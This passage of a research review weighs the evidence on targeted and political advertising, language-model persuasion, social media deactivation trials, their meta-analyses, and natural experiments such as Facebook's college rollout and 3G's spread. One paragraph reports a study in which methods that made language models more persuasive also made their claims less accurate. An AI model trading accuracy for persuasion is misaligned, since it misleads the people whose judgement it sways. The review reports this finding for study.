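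Meta also offers a "lift" test, which compares an advertisement with no advertisement. The system runs its normal selection for everyone, but withholds the advertisement from a randomly chosen control group just before display. Burtch and colleagues found that the groups in these tests differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in only 0.16% of comparisons. A lift test can therefore show that a campaign caused sales, but Braun and Schwartz point out that it can't show that one advertisement is more persuasive than another, because each advertisement's result applies to a different mix of people.

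Burtch and colleagues say the imbalance in A/B tests is intentional, since advertisers want to know how a campaign will perform in practice. By that standard, the beauty retailer learned something useful, because the matched campaign sold more, whatever the reason. But the study is much weaker evidence that matching a message to someone's personality changes what they do. Among people chosen for low openness, the matched crossword advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one only 8,926. Unequal numbers don't distort a percentage by themselves, but they suggest that Facebook treated the two versions differently. Academics often mischaracterize these tests, and Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) wrote a guide to reporting them, entitled *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*.

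### Taking political advertisements away

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, run as part of Meta's partnership with academics around the 2020 American election. For the six weeks before the vote, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with non-political ones. Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study concerned advertisements.

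The control group on Facebook saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing such advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, trust in the election, participation, turnout or opinions of Trump. The results are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge and polarization, and larger than 0.024 standard deviations on opinions of Trump.

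Another group of Facebook users lost only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters or of people who had visited their websites. These made up 62% of the political advertisements in the control group. Removing them had no significant effect either, after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. This is the most direct evidence so far about microtargeting in a real campaign, and it does not support the idea that such targeting is especially powerful.

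Of the presidential advertisements people saw, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Democrats and Republicans mainly saw advertisements from their own party, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had already decided. Allcott and colleagues warn that advertising may have a larger effect earlier in a campaign, or in elections where voters know less about the candidates.

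Survey experiments can test persuasive advertisements specifically, because the researchers decide who watches them. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 real advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. According to the Climate Advocacy Lab's summary, the advertisements slightly changed opinions of the candidates but had no significant effect on how people intended to vote. The effects also differed little between circumstances, which weakens the case for targeting, because choosing viewers carefully achieves little if an advertisement has about the same effect on everyone.

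A 2018 review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached an even more pessimistic conclusion. In general elections, it found, the effects of early persuasion have worn off by polling day and late persuasion "fails reliably" (quoted in Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022).

### Messages written by language models

Campaigns once had to pay someone to write each version of a message. A language model can write a different one for every voter, so even a small benefit from targeting might become worth pursuing. Meta's AdLlama doesn't tailor its text to individual readers, but other systems could.

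Several studies have found that people respond better to text that suits their personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants judged iPhone advertisements written by AI. People one standard deviation more extraverted than average were willing to pay $33 more for the phone after an advertisement aimed at extraverts. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 2,851 people across four British samples each rated ten political advertisements and tended to find those that matched their personality more persuasive. The effect is hard to guard against, according to a later study titled *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

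But people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without being persuaded by it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* defends its use of ratings by citing a review in which such ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained.

Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones can also exaggerate the value of targeting. Suppose support for a policy averages 50 out of 100 among people who read nothing, 56 after a generic message, 57 after a matched message and 54 after a mismatched one. Support is 3 points higher after the matched message than after the mismatched one. But a campaign without personal data would send the generic message, which already raises support by 6 points, so targeting adds only 1 point.

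Large trials suggest that tailoring political messages to individuals adds little to their persuasive effect. In a 2024 study in *PNAS*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, either tailored to their personal details or not. The messages changed people's opinions, but the tailored ones were not more persuasive than the others to a statistically significant degree. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and a larger team tested conversations between 76,977 people and 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions increased it by up to 27%, while personalisation had a much smaller effect.

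Francesco Salvi and colleagues' 2025 trial with 900 participants is often cited as evidence that personalization increases persuasion. GPT-4 debated more persuasively than humans when given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. Without those facts, its advantage over humans wasn't statistically significant. These results don't establish that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the facts than without them, because a significant result and a non-significant one can differ by very little.

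*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found a similar pattern in commercial advertising. Ads written by language models were about as good as human ones when both were tailored to personality, and better when they used general persuasive techniques.

Rules against using personal data would therefore miss most of the persuasive power that these trials found. The *Science* study found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who changes their mind because of a false claim hasn't exercised informed judgement, even if the message wasn't tailored to them. Models have improved a lot since these trials, and newer ones may be better at both tailoring messages and arguing.

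### Who sees an advertisement

Delivery algorithms also shape who sees ordinary advertisements, even when the buyer asks for a broad audience. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) was the original study of this on Facebook. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* describes how advertisements aimed at the same people could reach an audience that was more than 95% female or less than 15% female, depending only on their content.

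Price is one reason an advertisement may reach some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Bias?* tested an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was open to both sexes. More men than women saw it on every platform tried, because other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach women. If shops will pay 10 cents to reach a woman and 6 cents to reach a man, a careers campaign that offers 8 cents for anybody will reach only men, even though no advertiser intends to discriminate.

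Predicted interest is another cause, and it matters more for politics, because Facebook's auction weights each bid by the predicted chance of a response. Suppose a Democratic campaign wants clicks, and a place in the feed costs 8 cents. If Facebook predicts that 2% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans will click, the campaign has to bid $4 per click to reach a Democrat but $8 to reach a Republican.

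*Ad Delivery Algorithms* found that Facebook delivered real political advertisements mainly to people it judged likely to agree with them, even when the buyer chose a politically mixed audience. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) reports that Facebook may charge two politicians very different prices to reach the same audience at the same time.

This makes it more expensive for campaigns to reach the other party's supporters. Allcott and colleagues found that the presidential advertisements people saw from the opposing party most often aimed to persuade, whereas those from their own party mostly asked for money. The extra cost therefore falls most heavily on attempts to persuade. It is unclear how much this narrowed what people saw in 2020, because campaigns used their own data to target between 73% and 90% of presidential advertisements on Facebook, depending on the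 definition of "presidential", and may have wanted to reach mostly their own supporters.

The political tests date from 2019. Burtch and colleagues found that Meta was still sending different advertisements to different audiences in 2025, but they saw no imbalance in 20 tests where both versions had the same carefully chosen settings. Part of the skew may therefore come from the options advertisers select, such as letting Meta decide whether to use Facebook or Instagram.

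### What advertising does to the people who see it

Facebook has for years shown no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users. If advertising made people miserable, one might expect these users to value the platform more. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people, some from this group and some who saw advertisements as usual, and used real payments to find out how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The typical answer was about $32, with no significant difference between the groups. The study could rule out that advertisements reduced this value by more than about 10%.

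Either most people don't much mind advertisements, or the useful ones make up for the nuisance. But the payment someone demands to give up Facebook doesn't measure their wellbeing, since a person who uses it compulsively might demand a lot.

Political advertisements may be less welcome than others. When Allcott and colleagues replaced them on Facebook, engagement with political content rose by 0.02 standard deviations, although this increase could be due to chance.

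Targeted advertising can also affect how people see themselves. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), young people who believed an ad had been chosen because of their online behaviour came to see themselves as more "sophisticated" or "environmentally conscious", depending on what the ad implied about them. What they wanted may have changed too, but the experiments give no reason to think the ads made them unhappy.

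### When a small effect could decide an election

Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 12,000 votes out of five million, a margin of 0.24 percentage points. The trial that removed political advertisements can't exclude an effect of that size. Its best estimate is that a full set of Facebook advertisements gained a party 2 net votes for every 100 of its own supporters, with a plausible range from −0.2 to 4.2. (Someone who switches from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes.)

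If both parties have the same number of supporters and gain votes from them at the same rate, the effects cancel out. But suppose that half the voters in a state lean towards each party, all of them use Facebook, and one party gains 2 votes per 100 supporters while the other gains 1.5. The first party then has a net gain of 0.25 votes per 100 voters, just enough to win Georgia.

Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that television advertising gains about six net votes per $1,000. Their own results for Facebook are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to 30 net votes per $1,000. At the television rate, 12,000 votes would cost $2 million, a small sum in a presidential campaign.

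The argument requires the effect to be real, though the estimate is compatible with zero, and to last until people vote, which Kalla and Broockman doubt. It also requires additional spending to work about as well as earlier spending, even though the extra money will often go toward reaching someone a tenth time after they ignored the first nine advertisements. Most importantly, it requires one side to have an advantage that the other doesn't match. Hewitt (2024) identifies one possible source of such an advantage. Because it is hard to guess which advertisements persuade, campaigns gain by testing them, and the gains go mainly to campaigns that can afford to run the most persuasive ones on a large scale.

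Even then, the evidence would show only that advertising can decide a very close election, which was true before Facebook existed. Blaming targeting would require evidence that spending the same money on untargeted advertisements would not have changed the result. Blaming the delivery algorithm would require evidence that it made it cheaper for one party to reach the voters who could decide the election.

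## Experiments that pay people to leave or cut down

Trials that change the ranking or remove advertisements leave most of a platform in place. A blunter method is to pay people to stop using the platform, or to use it less, and compare them with people who carry on. These trials come closest to testing whether an ordinary user would feel better without the app.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

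The largest trial came from the same partnership between Meta and academics as the 2020 ranking experiments. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone was offered money to stay off for the first week, the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away.

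After the election, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into an index.

Some people cheated a little. On a typical day, 15–20% of those who were supposed to be away used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. To estimate what complete abstinence would do, the researchers in effect divided:

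effect of leaving = difference in mood between the groups ÷ difference in use between the groups

Facebook use differed between the groups by 87% of the control group's level, so a mood difference of about 0.052 SD implies that stopping use entirely has an effect of 0.060 SD.

| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional index | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
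| Depression | −0.039 SD | −0.026 SD |
| Anxiety | −0.028 SD | −0.024 SD |
| Time on the platform's app | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
| Time on all phone apps | −9 minutes a day | No significant change |

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect is equivalent to four people in a hundred giving an answer one step better, such as feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

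The Instagram result is also uncertain. Alone, it would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016), but the trial had 61 main and secondary outcomes, most of them political. After adjustment for that many tests, the p-value rises to 0.139, well above the 0.05 threshold that the researchers had set in advance. The Facebook result remains well below that threshold after the same adjustment (p = 0.002).

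### Where the time went

Around a quarter of the participants let the researchers record their phone use. Among them, people who left Facebook spent three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. They used nearly every other app a little more, including TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and web browsers. So if leaving Instagram improved people's mood, more time offline probably wasn't the reason. The trial compared Instagram with the apps people used instead, so if those apps are equally bad for mood, the trial would have shown no effect however harmful Instagram is.

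Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger ones. The Instagram result fits the common worry about young women, but the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons before the trial. They divided the participants in several ways, and the differences between the four age and sex groups on Instagram could be due to chance (p = 0.062). The result is a good reason to run a trial on young women. There is no direct evidence here about girls under 18, because the researchers didn't recruit them.

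Heavy users didn't benefit significantly more from leaving than light users, though they should benefit most if time on a platform causes the harm. People who were unhappy at the start also didn't benefit significantly more than the rest.

The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in a hundred finished the study. The study excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, which removed the people who benefit most from Facebook and those least able to stop using it. Weighting the sample by characteristics such as politics and education can't correct for that.

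The trial does show that correlational methods can be badly wrong. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard correlational techniques to the same participants, the results differed from the experimental estimates in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### The same trial's political results

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), the clearest effect on participants' politics was a drop in an index of political participation. It fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They were about as likely to vote as before, and the results rule out a change in turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points either way.

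People who left Facebook knew less about the news, by 0.098 SD. They were less likely to know, for example, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. But they were also less likely to believe some false stories, including one about millions of fraudulent ballots. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones rose by 0.042 SD, although this wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for multiple tests.

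An earlier trial suggested a larger effect on polarization. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The table compares the two trials. Issue polarization is the gap between the parties' supporters in their opinions on policy.

| Effect of leaving | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
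|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.06 SD (not significant) | −0.031 SD (not significant) | −0.030 SD (not significant) |
| Issue polarization | −0.10 SD | Within 0.04 SD of zero | Within 0.04 SD of zero |

Allcott and colleagues suggest that the difference in issue polarization arose because a presidential campaign reaches people through so many other channels that Facebook adds little. The two trials also asked about different issues. The 2018 estimate may also have been too high, since that trial was less than a tenth the size of the other.

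The effect on affective polarization was about as large as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which reduced it by 0.03 SD without asking anyone to leave. The samples and elections differed, but there is no sign that leaving a platform reduces partisan hostility more than improving its feed does.

Leaving Facebook may have lowered Trump's vote relative to Biden's, which would matter a great deal if the effect were real. The researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. The average fell by 0.026 among people who left Facebook, equivalent to 1.3% of Trump's voters switching to Biden. The result just missed the threshold for significance after adjustment. There is also reason to doubt it because people's opinion of Trump barely changed, and that change would predict a fall of only about 0.008.

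### Why the reviews disagree

In dozens of smaller trials, researchers have asked people to give up social media or cut down, and several teams have averaged the results in meta-analyses. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026) covers 35 studies, most of them one to three weeks long with college-age participants. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) covers 32 articles. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) includes only randomised trials that measured depression. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues, 2025) includes only studies in which people gave up at least one platform completely.

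| Review | Participants | Outcome | Average benefit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 7,160 | Depressive symptoms | 0.22 SD (0.12 to 0.32) |
| May and colleagues | 1,491 | Depressive symptoms | 0.28 SD (0.13 to 0.43) |
| Burnell and colleagues | 5,544 | Subjective wellbeing | 0.17 SD (0.08 to 0.27) |
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 4,674 | Life satisfaction | 0.03 SD (−0.17 to 0.22) |

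The last review, by Lemahieu and colleagues, is usually described as a null result. It found no significant effect on life satisfaction, positive emotions or negative emotions. But its interval for life satisfaction is wide enough to include the 0.17 SD that Burnell and colleagues found, so the two reviews don't contradict each other. Lemahieu and colleagues had ten studies, some with fewer than 100 people, and left out depression, the outcome on which other reviews find some of the clearest benefits.

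The choice of outcome was also central to a bitter argument about a 2024 review by Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University. He pooled 27 experiments, found an average effect indistinguishable from zero, and concluded that reducing social media time has no impact on mental health. Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt, who argue that social media has made many teenagers mentally ill, objected in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* that Ferguson had averaged depression, loneliness, life satisfaction and passing moods into one number for each study.

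Shores of Academia's blog critique *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* took Ferguson's numbers for the 21 experiments that had people cut down on social media in daily life and sorted them by the experiment's length and outcome. Positive numbers mean people did better with less social media.

| Length | Studies that measured depression or anxiety | Studies that measured only other kinds of wellbeing |
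|---|---|---|
| One day | None | −0.18 SD (3 studies) |
| One week | +0.25 SD (4 studies) | −0.21 SD (4 studies) |
| Several weeks | +0.27 SD (7 studies) | +0.04 SD (3 studies) |

According to the critique, the negative numbers reflect withdrawal. Someone who gives up Instagram may be bored and irritable that evening, yet less depressed two weeks later. If so, averaging the two effects understates the later benefit.

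This is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. Each cell holds a handful of studies, the averages aren't weighted by study size, and the critic chose the categories after seeing the results. Rausch and Haidt had sorted the studies similarly, and the statistician Matthew Jané called their analysis "completely inappropriate" in *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response*. A more formal reanalysis does support Rausch and Haidt on the length of breaks. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, dropped the studies that hadn't asked people to cut down or abstain. They found that breaks of less than a week made people worse off by 0.175 SD, while longer ones made them better off by 0.156 SD.

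Ferguson's critics also accuse him of plain errors. According to Shores of Academia, the study he scored as the strongest evidence against a benefit, by Andrew Lepp and a colleague, had found a benefit. Lepp agreed with the critic, while Ferguson stood by his interpretation. Because the margin of error in Ferguson's review only just included zero, correcting one such score might have made the result statistically significant. That would weaken his main conclusion, but it would not make the average effect large.

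### Length, samples and small trials

Researchers still haven't settled whether longer breaks help more. The 2026 synthesis found larger effects on depressive symptoms in longer trials, but Burnell and colleagues, Lemahieu and colleagues, and May and colleagues found no consistent pattern. One of the longest trials, described in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, limited people to ten minutes a day for nine weeks and found no effect on their wellbeing. The five extra weeks in Allcott and colleagues' trial produced a smaller effect than many one-week trials did.

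The typical participant in the trials these reviews cover is a woman of 23 or 24, often a student. ScienceBlog reported that a 2026 review of 40 randomised experiments found none that included anyone under 16, so the trials can't show what a ban on younger teenagers' accounts would do. Many participants were also in good mental health, which left them little room to improve. A trial described in PsyPost's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* recruited distressed young people for this reason.

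A small trial that gets a significant result will also usually overestimate an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial. With 140 people split evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups ordinarily has to reach about 0.33 SD to be statistically significant, which is more than five times that effect. If journals prefer significant results, the published average will therefore be too high.

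May and colleagues checked for this bias with a method that estimates how many studies are missing from a lopsided set of results. Adjusting for the missing studies lowered their average only from 0.28 to 0.25 SD. When Lemahieu and colleagues used the same method, it suggested instead that studies showing a benefit were missing, but they disregarded this result because their other tests found no bias. With only ten studies in each review, none of these tests is very informative.

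The 2026 synthesis cannot have included the largest trial, because its 35 studies together have fewer than a quarter of that trial's participants. In that trial, leaving Facebook reduced depression by 0.039 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.026 SD. Adding those results and counting every person equally would lower the synthesis's average benefit for depression from 0.22 SD to about 0.07. Meta-analyses don't usually weight studies so heavily by size when their results vary this much, and many of the smaller trials restricted all social media, which may do more than giving up one app. Still, the synthesis also estimates that a short-term global reduction in use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms, which is a lot to infer from brief trials on a few thousand mostly young volunteers.

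### People know that they have quit

People in all of these trials may feel better because they expect to, an objection Meta raised to its own unpublished study, Project Mercury. Of the 23 studies in *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, 22 were of low quality. The main reasons included problems with blinding and selection.

The objection is most serious when the effect is small. The 2020 trial's average effect amounts to about four people in a hundred choosing an answer one step better, so a little wishful thinking could explain all of it. Allcott and colleagues reduced the risk by having the control group quit for a week too, but those people knew they had long since gone back. Expectations can also reduce a benefit, because someone who dreads losing touch with friends may feel worse from the start.

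Without a control group, researchers could mistake improvement that would have happened anyway for an effect of quitting. In one trial, students who gave up Instagram for a week became less depressed and gained self-esteem. So did the students who kept using it, and the two groups' improvements didn't differ significantly.

Many participants asked to quit social media don't fully quit, either. In one of the studies that Lemahieu and colleagues reviewed, 59% of participants visited social media at least once during the week they were supposed to stay off it. In another, only 13.7% stayed off it all week, though participants cut their use by 83% on average. May and colleagues found that asking people to limit their use helped with depression about twice as much as asking them to give it up, but this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be because moderate use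 keeps people in touch with friends, or because a limit is easier to follow.

### Use that people would rather avoid

Whether a platform serves its users depends on more than their mood. A person can be cheerful and still spend an hour a day on a platform they meant to use for ten minutes. This unintended time is closer to manipulation than mood is, because training a feed for engagement rewards an hour the user regrets as much as one they planned.

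For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song installed an app on the phones of about 2,000 American adults to track their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. These participants used the apps 56 minutes less a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes less a day, which suggests that part of ordinary use is habit.

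Other participants were not paid but could set their own daily time limits on each app. They used the apps 22 minutes less a day over 12 weeks. People with perfect self-control would not need these limits, because they would stop when they wanted to. Using the results from both groups in a mathematical model of habit and temptation, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use, or about 47 minutes a day for someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps.

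The figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the experiment took place in 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people at home. The experiment also doesn't show that ranking algorithms cause the overuse, since people eat more crisps than they intend to without any algorithm involved. But it is good evidence that time spent is a poor measure of what people want, even though engineers often treat it as one.

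Effects also persisted after the deactivation trials. Nearly two months after the 2020 payments ended, people who had left were still spending less time on the platforms, with average reductions over that period of 23% for Facebook and 15% for Instagram. After the 2018 trial, people also valued Facebook less than before. They may have broken a habit or found that they didn't miss Facebook much.

### Staying because everyone else does

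Some people who would like to be rid of an app stay on it because their friends use it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much they would have to pay students to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, so by the usual economic measure both apps are valuable to their users.

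The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of the other students at users' universities along with their own. On average, users were willing to pay $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. By their own valuations, about 64% of TikTok's users and 48% of Instagram's would have been better off if nobody had the app.

The TikTok figures show how such a trap works. If the average user values a month in which nobody uses TikTok at $0, they value a month in which everyone uses it at −$28, and a month in which everyone except them uses it at −$87. Quitting alone would therefore leave them $59 worse off than staying. It makes sense for each student to stay, even though most would prefer that TikTok didn't exist. This also makes such payments a less reliable measure of a platform's value. The $32 that people typically wanted to give up Facebook for a month might reflect how much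 they enjoy it or how much they would hate to be left out.

The answers depend on students believing that the researchers might get a whole university to log off, and students are unusually likely to share a social circle on one app. The trap doesn't need an algorithm, since people would also fear missing out if the feed were chronological. But because of the trap, experiments that pay scattered individuals to leave could understate the benefit of everyone leaving together, since each person who leaves alone risks being left out. They could also overstate it, if those who leave still hear the news and gossip from friends who stayed.

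### What leaving removes besides the algorithm

None of these trials can separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of everything else people lose when they leave. For example, leaving either of two hypothetical platforms could improve mood by 0.06 SD. On the first, the ranking lowers users' mood by 0.10 SD, while contact with friends raises it by 0.04 SD. On the second, the ranking has no effect, but users read distressing news that lowers their mood by 0.06 SD and that they would see under any ranking. Changing the algorithm would help only on the first platform.

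The results are also harder to interpret because most of the apps that people turn to instead have algorithms of their own. Someone who swaps Instagram for TikTok still uses a feed trained on engagement. If all such feeds caused the same harm, both groups in a trial would experience it, and comparing them would largely miss it. The trial could therefore find no effect from leaving even if the algorithms did serious damage.

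Researchers also can't work out the algorithm's share of the effect by subtracting one existing trial's result from another's. Switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on wellbeing, but that trial covered a different platform in a different year and used different questions. A better design would randomly assign users of one platform to keep their normal feed, switch to a chronological one or leave, and ask all three groups the same questions about their mood. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the ranking, and comparing the last two would show the effect of everything else on the platform.

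## Natural experiments: platform launches, internet access and bans

Trials that pay scattered individuals to quit a platform can't show what happens when a whole community gains or loses it. Researchers can't randomly assign Facebook to towns, but platforms and mobile networks have often reached some places before others. Economists treat these staggered arrivals as natural experiments and usually analyse them with a method called difference-in-differences.

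Suppose Facebook launches at North College in the autumn but not yet at South College. Students at both colleges report in surveys before and after the launch whether they have felt depressed.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North College (gets Facebook) | 30% | 34% | +4 points |
| South College (no Facebook yet) | 20% | 22% | +2 points |

North's rate ends up 12 points above South's, but most of that gap existed before Facebook. North's own rise of 4 points may be misleading too, because South's rate rose without Facebook. The method subtracts one change from the other:

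effect = (34 − 30) − (22 − 20) = 2 points

This assumes "parallel trends", meaning that without Facebook, North's rate would have risen by as many points as South's. If North's rate would instead have risen by the same proportion, a tenth, it would have reached 33%, and the effect of Facebook would be only 1 point. The more the two colleges' starting rates differ, the more the estimate depends on this assumption.

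### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, collected launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They combined these with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008. The survey didn't record who used Facebook, so the comparison covers everyone at a college, whether or not they used it. This makes little difference because about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005.

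After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health among students rose by 0.085 SD, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in a hundred. The increase in the index is about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. Symptoms worsened most among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits already put them at high risk, and these students also became more likely to seek treatment. Rates of anorexia and bulimia barely changed.

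Severe depression rose by 0.07 SD when Facebook arrived at a college, and people who left Facebook in the 2018 trial reported 0.09 SD less depression. If Facebook did much of its harm by changing campus life for everyone, its arrival should have a larger effect than one person quitting alone. Braghieri and colleagues therefore take the similarity as a sign that most of the harm comes from people's own use, though they warn that the two studies differ in many ways.

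They think the main cause is social comparison. People post the best parts of their lives, and readers who forget this conclude that everyone else is having more fun. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or had credit card debt, who might have expected to compare badly with their classmates. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more, although reported drinking changed much less. Beliefs about drug use didn't change, which fits the fact that students at the time often posted pictures of drinking on Facebook but rarely of drug use.

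The Facebook of those years had profiles and lists of friends, but no feed. If it harmed students, a ranking algorithm can't have been the cause, and abolishing ranking today might leave this kind of harm in place. Braghieri and colleagues suspect that later changes increased the harm, because a ranked feed on a phone shows people flattering pictures of their friends all day, even when they aren't looking for them. But they also note that comparisons may hurt less when the feed is full of strangers. They can't test either idea with their data.

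They also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among American students between 2000 and 2019. This assumes that the effect of the 2005 website stayed the same for the next 14 years, which is hard to believe given how much the product changed.

### Harvard and the community colleges

Facebook began with elite universities and reached community colleges last, so the order wasn't random. Dean Eckles, a social scientist who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, argues in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) that this weakens the result. He explains that colleges in the data fall into four groups by launch date, and that much of the useful evidence comes from comparing the first group with the last. Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the effect Braghieri and colleagues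 attribute to it. This is the North and South problem, and there is little reason to expect students at Harvard and at a community college to follow parallel trends.

Leaving out either the first or the last group makes the result statistically insignificant. Without the first, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD. Braghieri and colleagues replied that excluding the first group could understate the harm, because it had used Facebook for longest and had more students at risk. Eckles accepts that this matters for measuring the average effect. But he questions whether Facebook caused the change at all, since the mental health of a group at higher risk from the start might have worsened anyway.

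A second analysis in the same paper is a better reply because it compares students at the same college at the same time. In early 2006, a first-year at Harvard had had access to Facebook for one full semester and a final-year student for more than three. Students with longer exposure tended to have worse mental health. This comparison doesn't depend on Harvard resembling other colleges, but it does assume that the usual gap in mental health between first-years and final-years would otherwise have stayed the same. The two analyses have different weaknesses and find an effect in the same direction, so together they make the result more believable than either does alone, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

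### When the internet arrives

Studies of internet access cover far more people but test a much less specific cause. Braghieri and colleagues cite Dante Donati and others (2022), who found that high-speed internet increased mental disorders among young adults in Italy. Broadband brings games, pornography and late nights as well as social media, so we can't tell from this finding which of them was responsible.

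The largest study of politics is *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* by Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020). 3G was the first mobile technology that let people browse freely and watch videos on their phones. The researchers compared regions that got 3G earlier with regions that got it later, using Gallup interviews with 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In the average region, 39% of people gained coverage over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%.

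Richer or more restless regions might have got 3G sooner, so the researchers also used the frequency of lightning strikes. Frequent strikes delay 3G because they cause power surges that make networks expensive to run, and lightning has no obvious influence on what people think of their government. This method confirmed the result. Confidence in the local police, whose work people can judge without the internet, didn't change.

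3G reduced approval of governments only where they didn't censor the internet, and reduced it more where they controlled the traditional media. The least corrupt governments, such as Denmark's, became more popular. After the Panama Papers exposed secret offshore companies in 2016, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G. Much of the lost trust therefore seems to come from people learning true things about their rulers, which most supporters of democracy would welcome, rather than from manipulation.

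The election results are harder to explain this way. In 33 European democracies, the average region's 3G coverage grew from 37% to 90% of the population. Guriev and colleagues estimate that this growth had the following effects.

| | Change in share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Governing parties | −4.7 points |
| Right-wing populists | +4.6 points |
| Left-wing populists | +3.6 points |
| Other opposition parties | No gain |

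Among opposition parties, only populists gained. Better information about bad government doesn't explain this on its own, because it should have helped other opposition parties too. Feeds that reward outrage could explain the difference, but so could populists' skill at speaking to voters directly. Guriev and colleagues had no data to test how much false stories contributed. One of their examples is false claims on WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election, but WhatsApp passes messages between people without a ranked feed.

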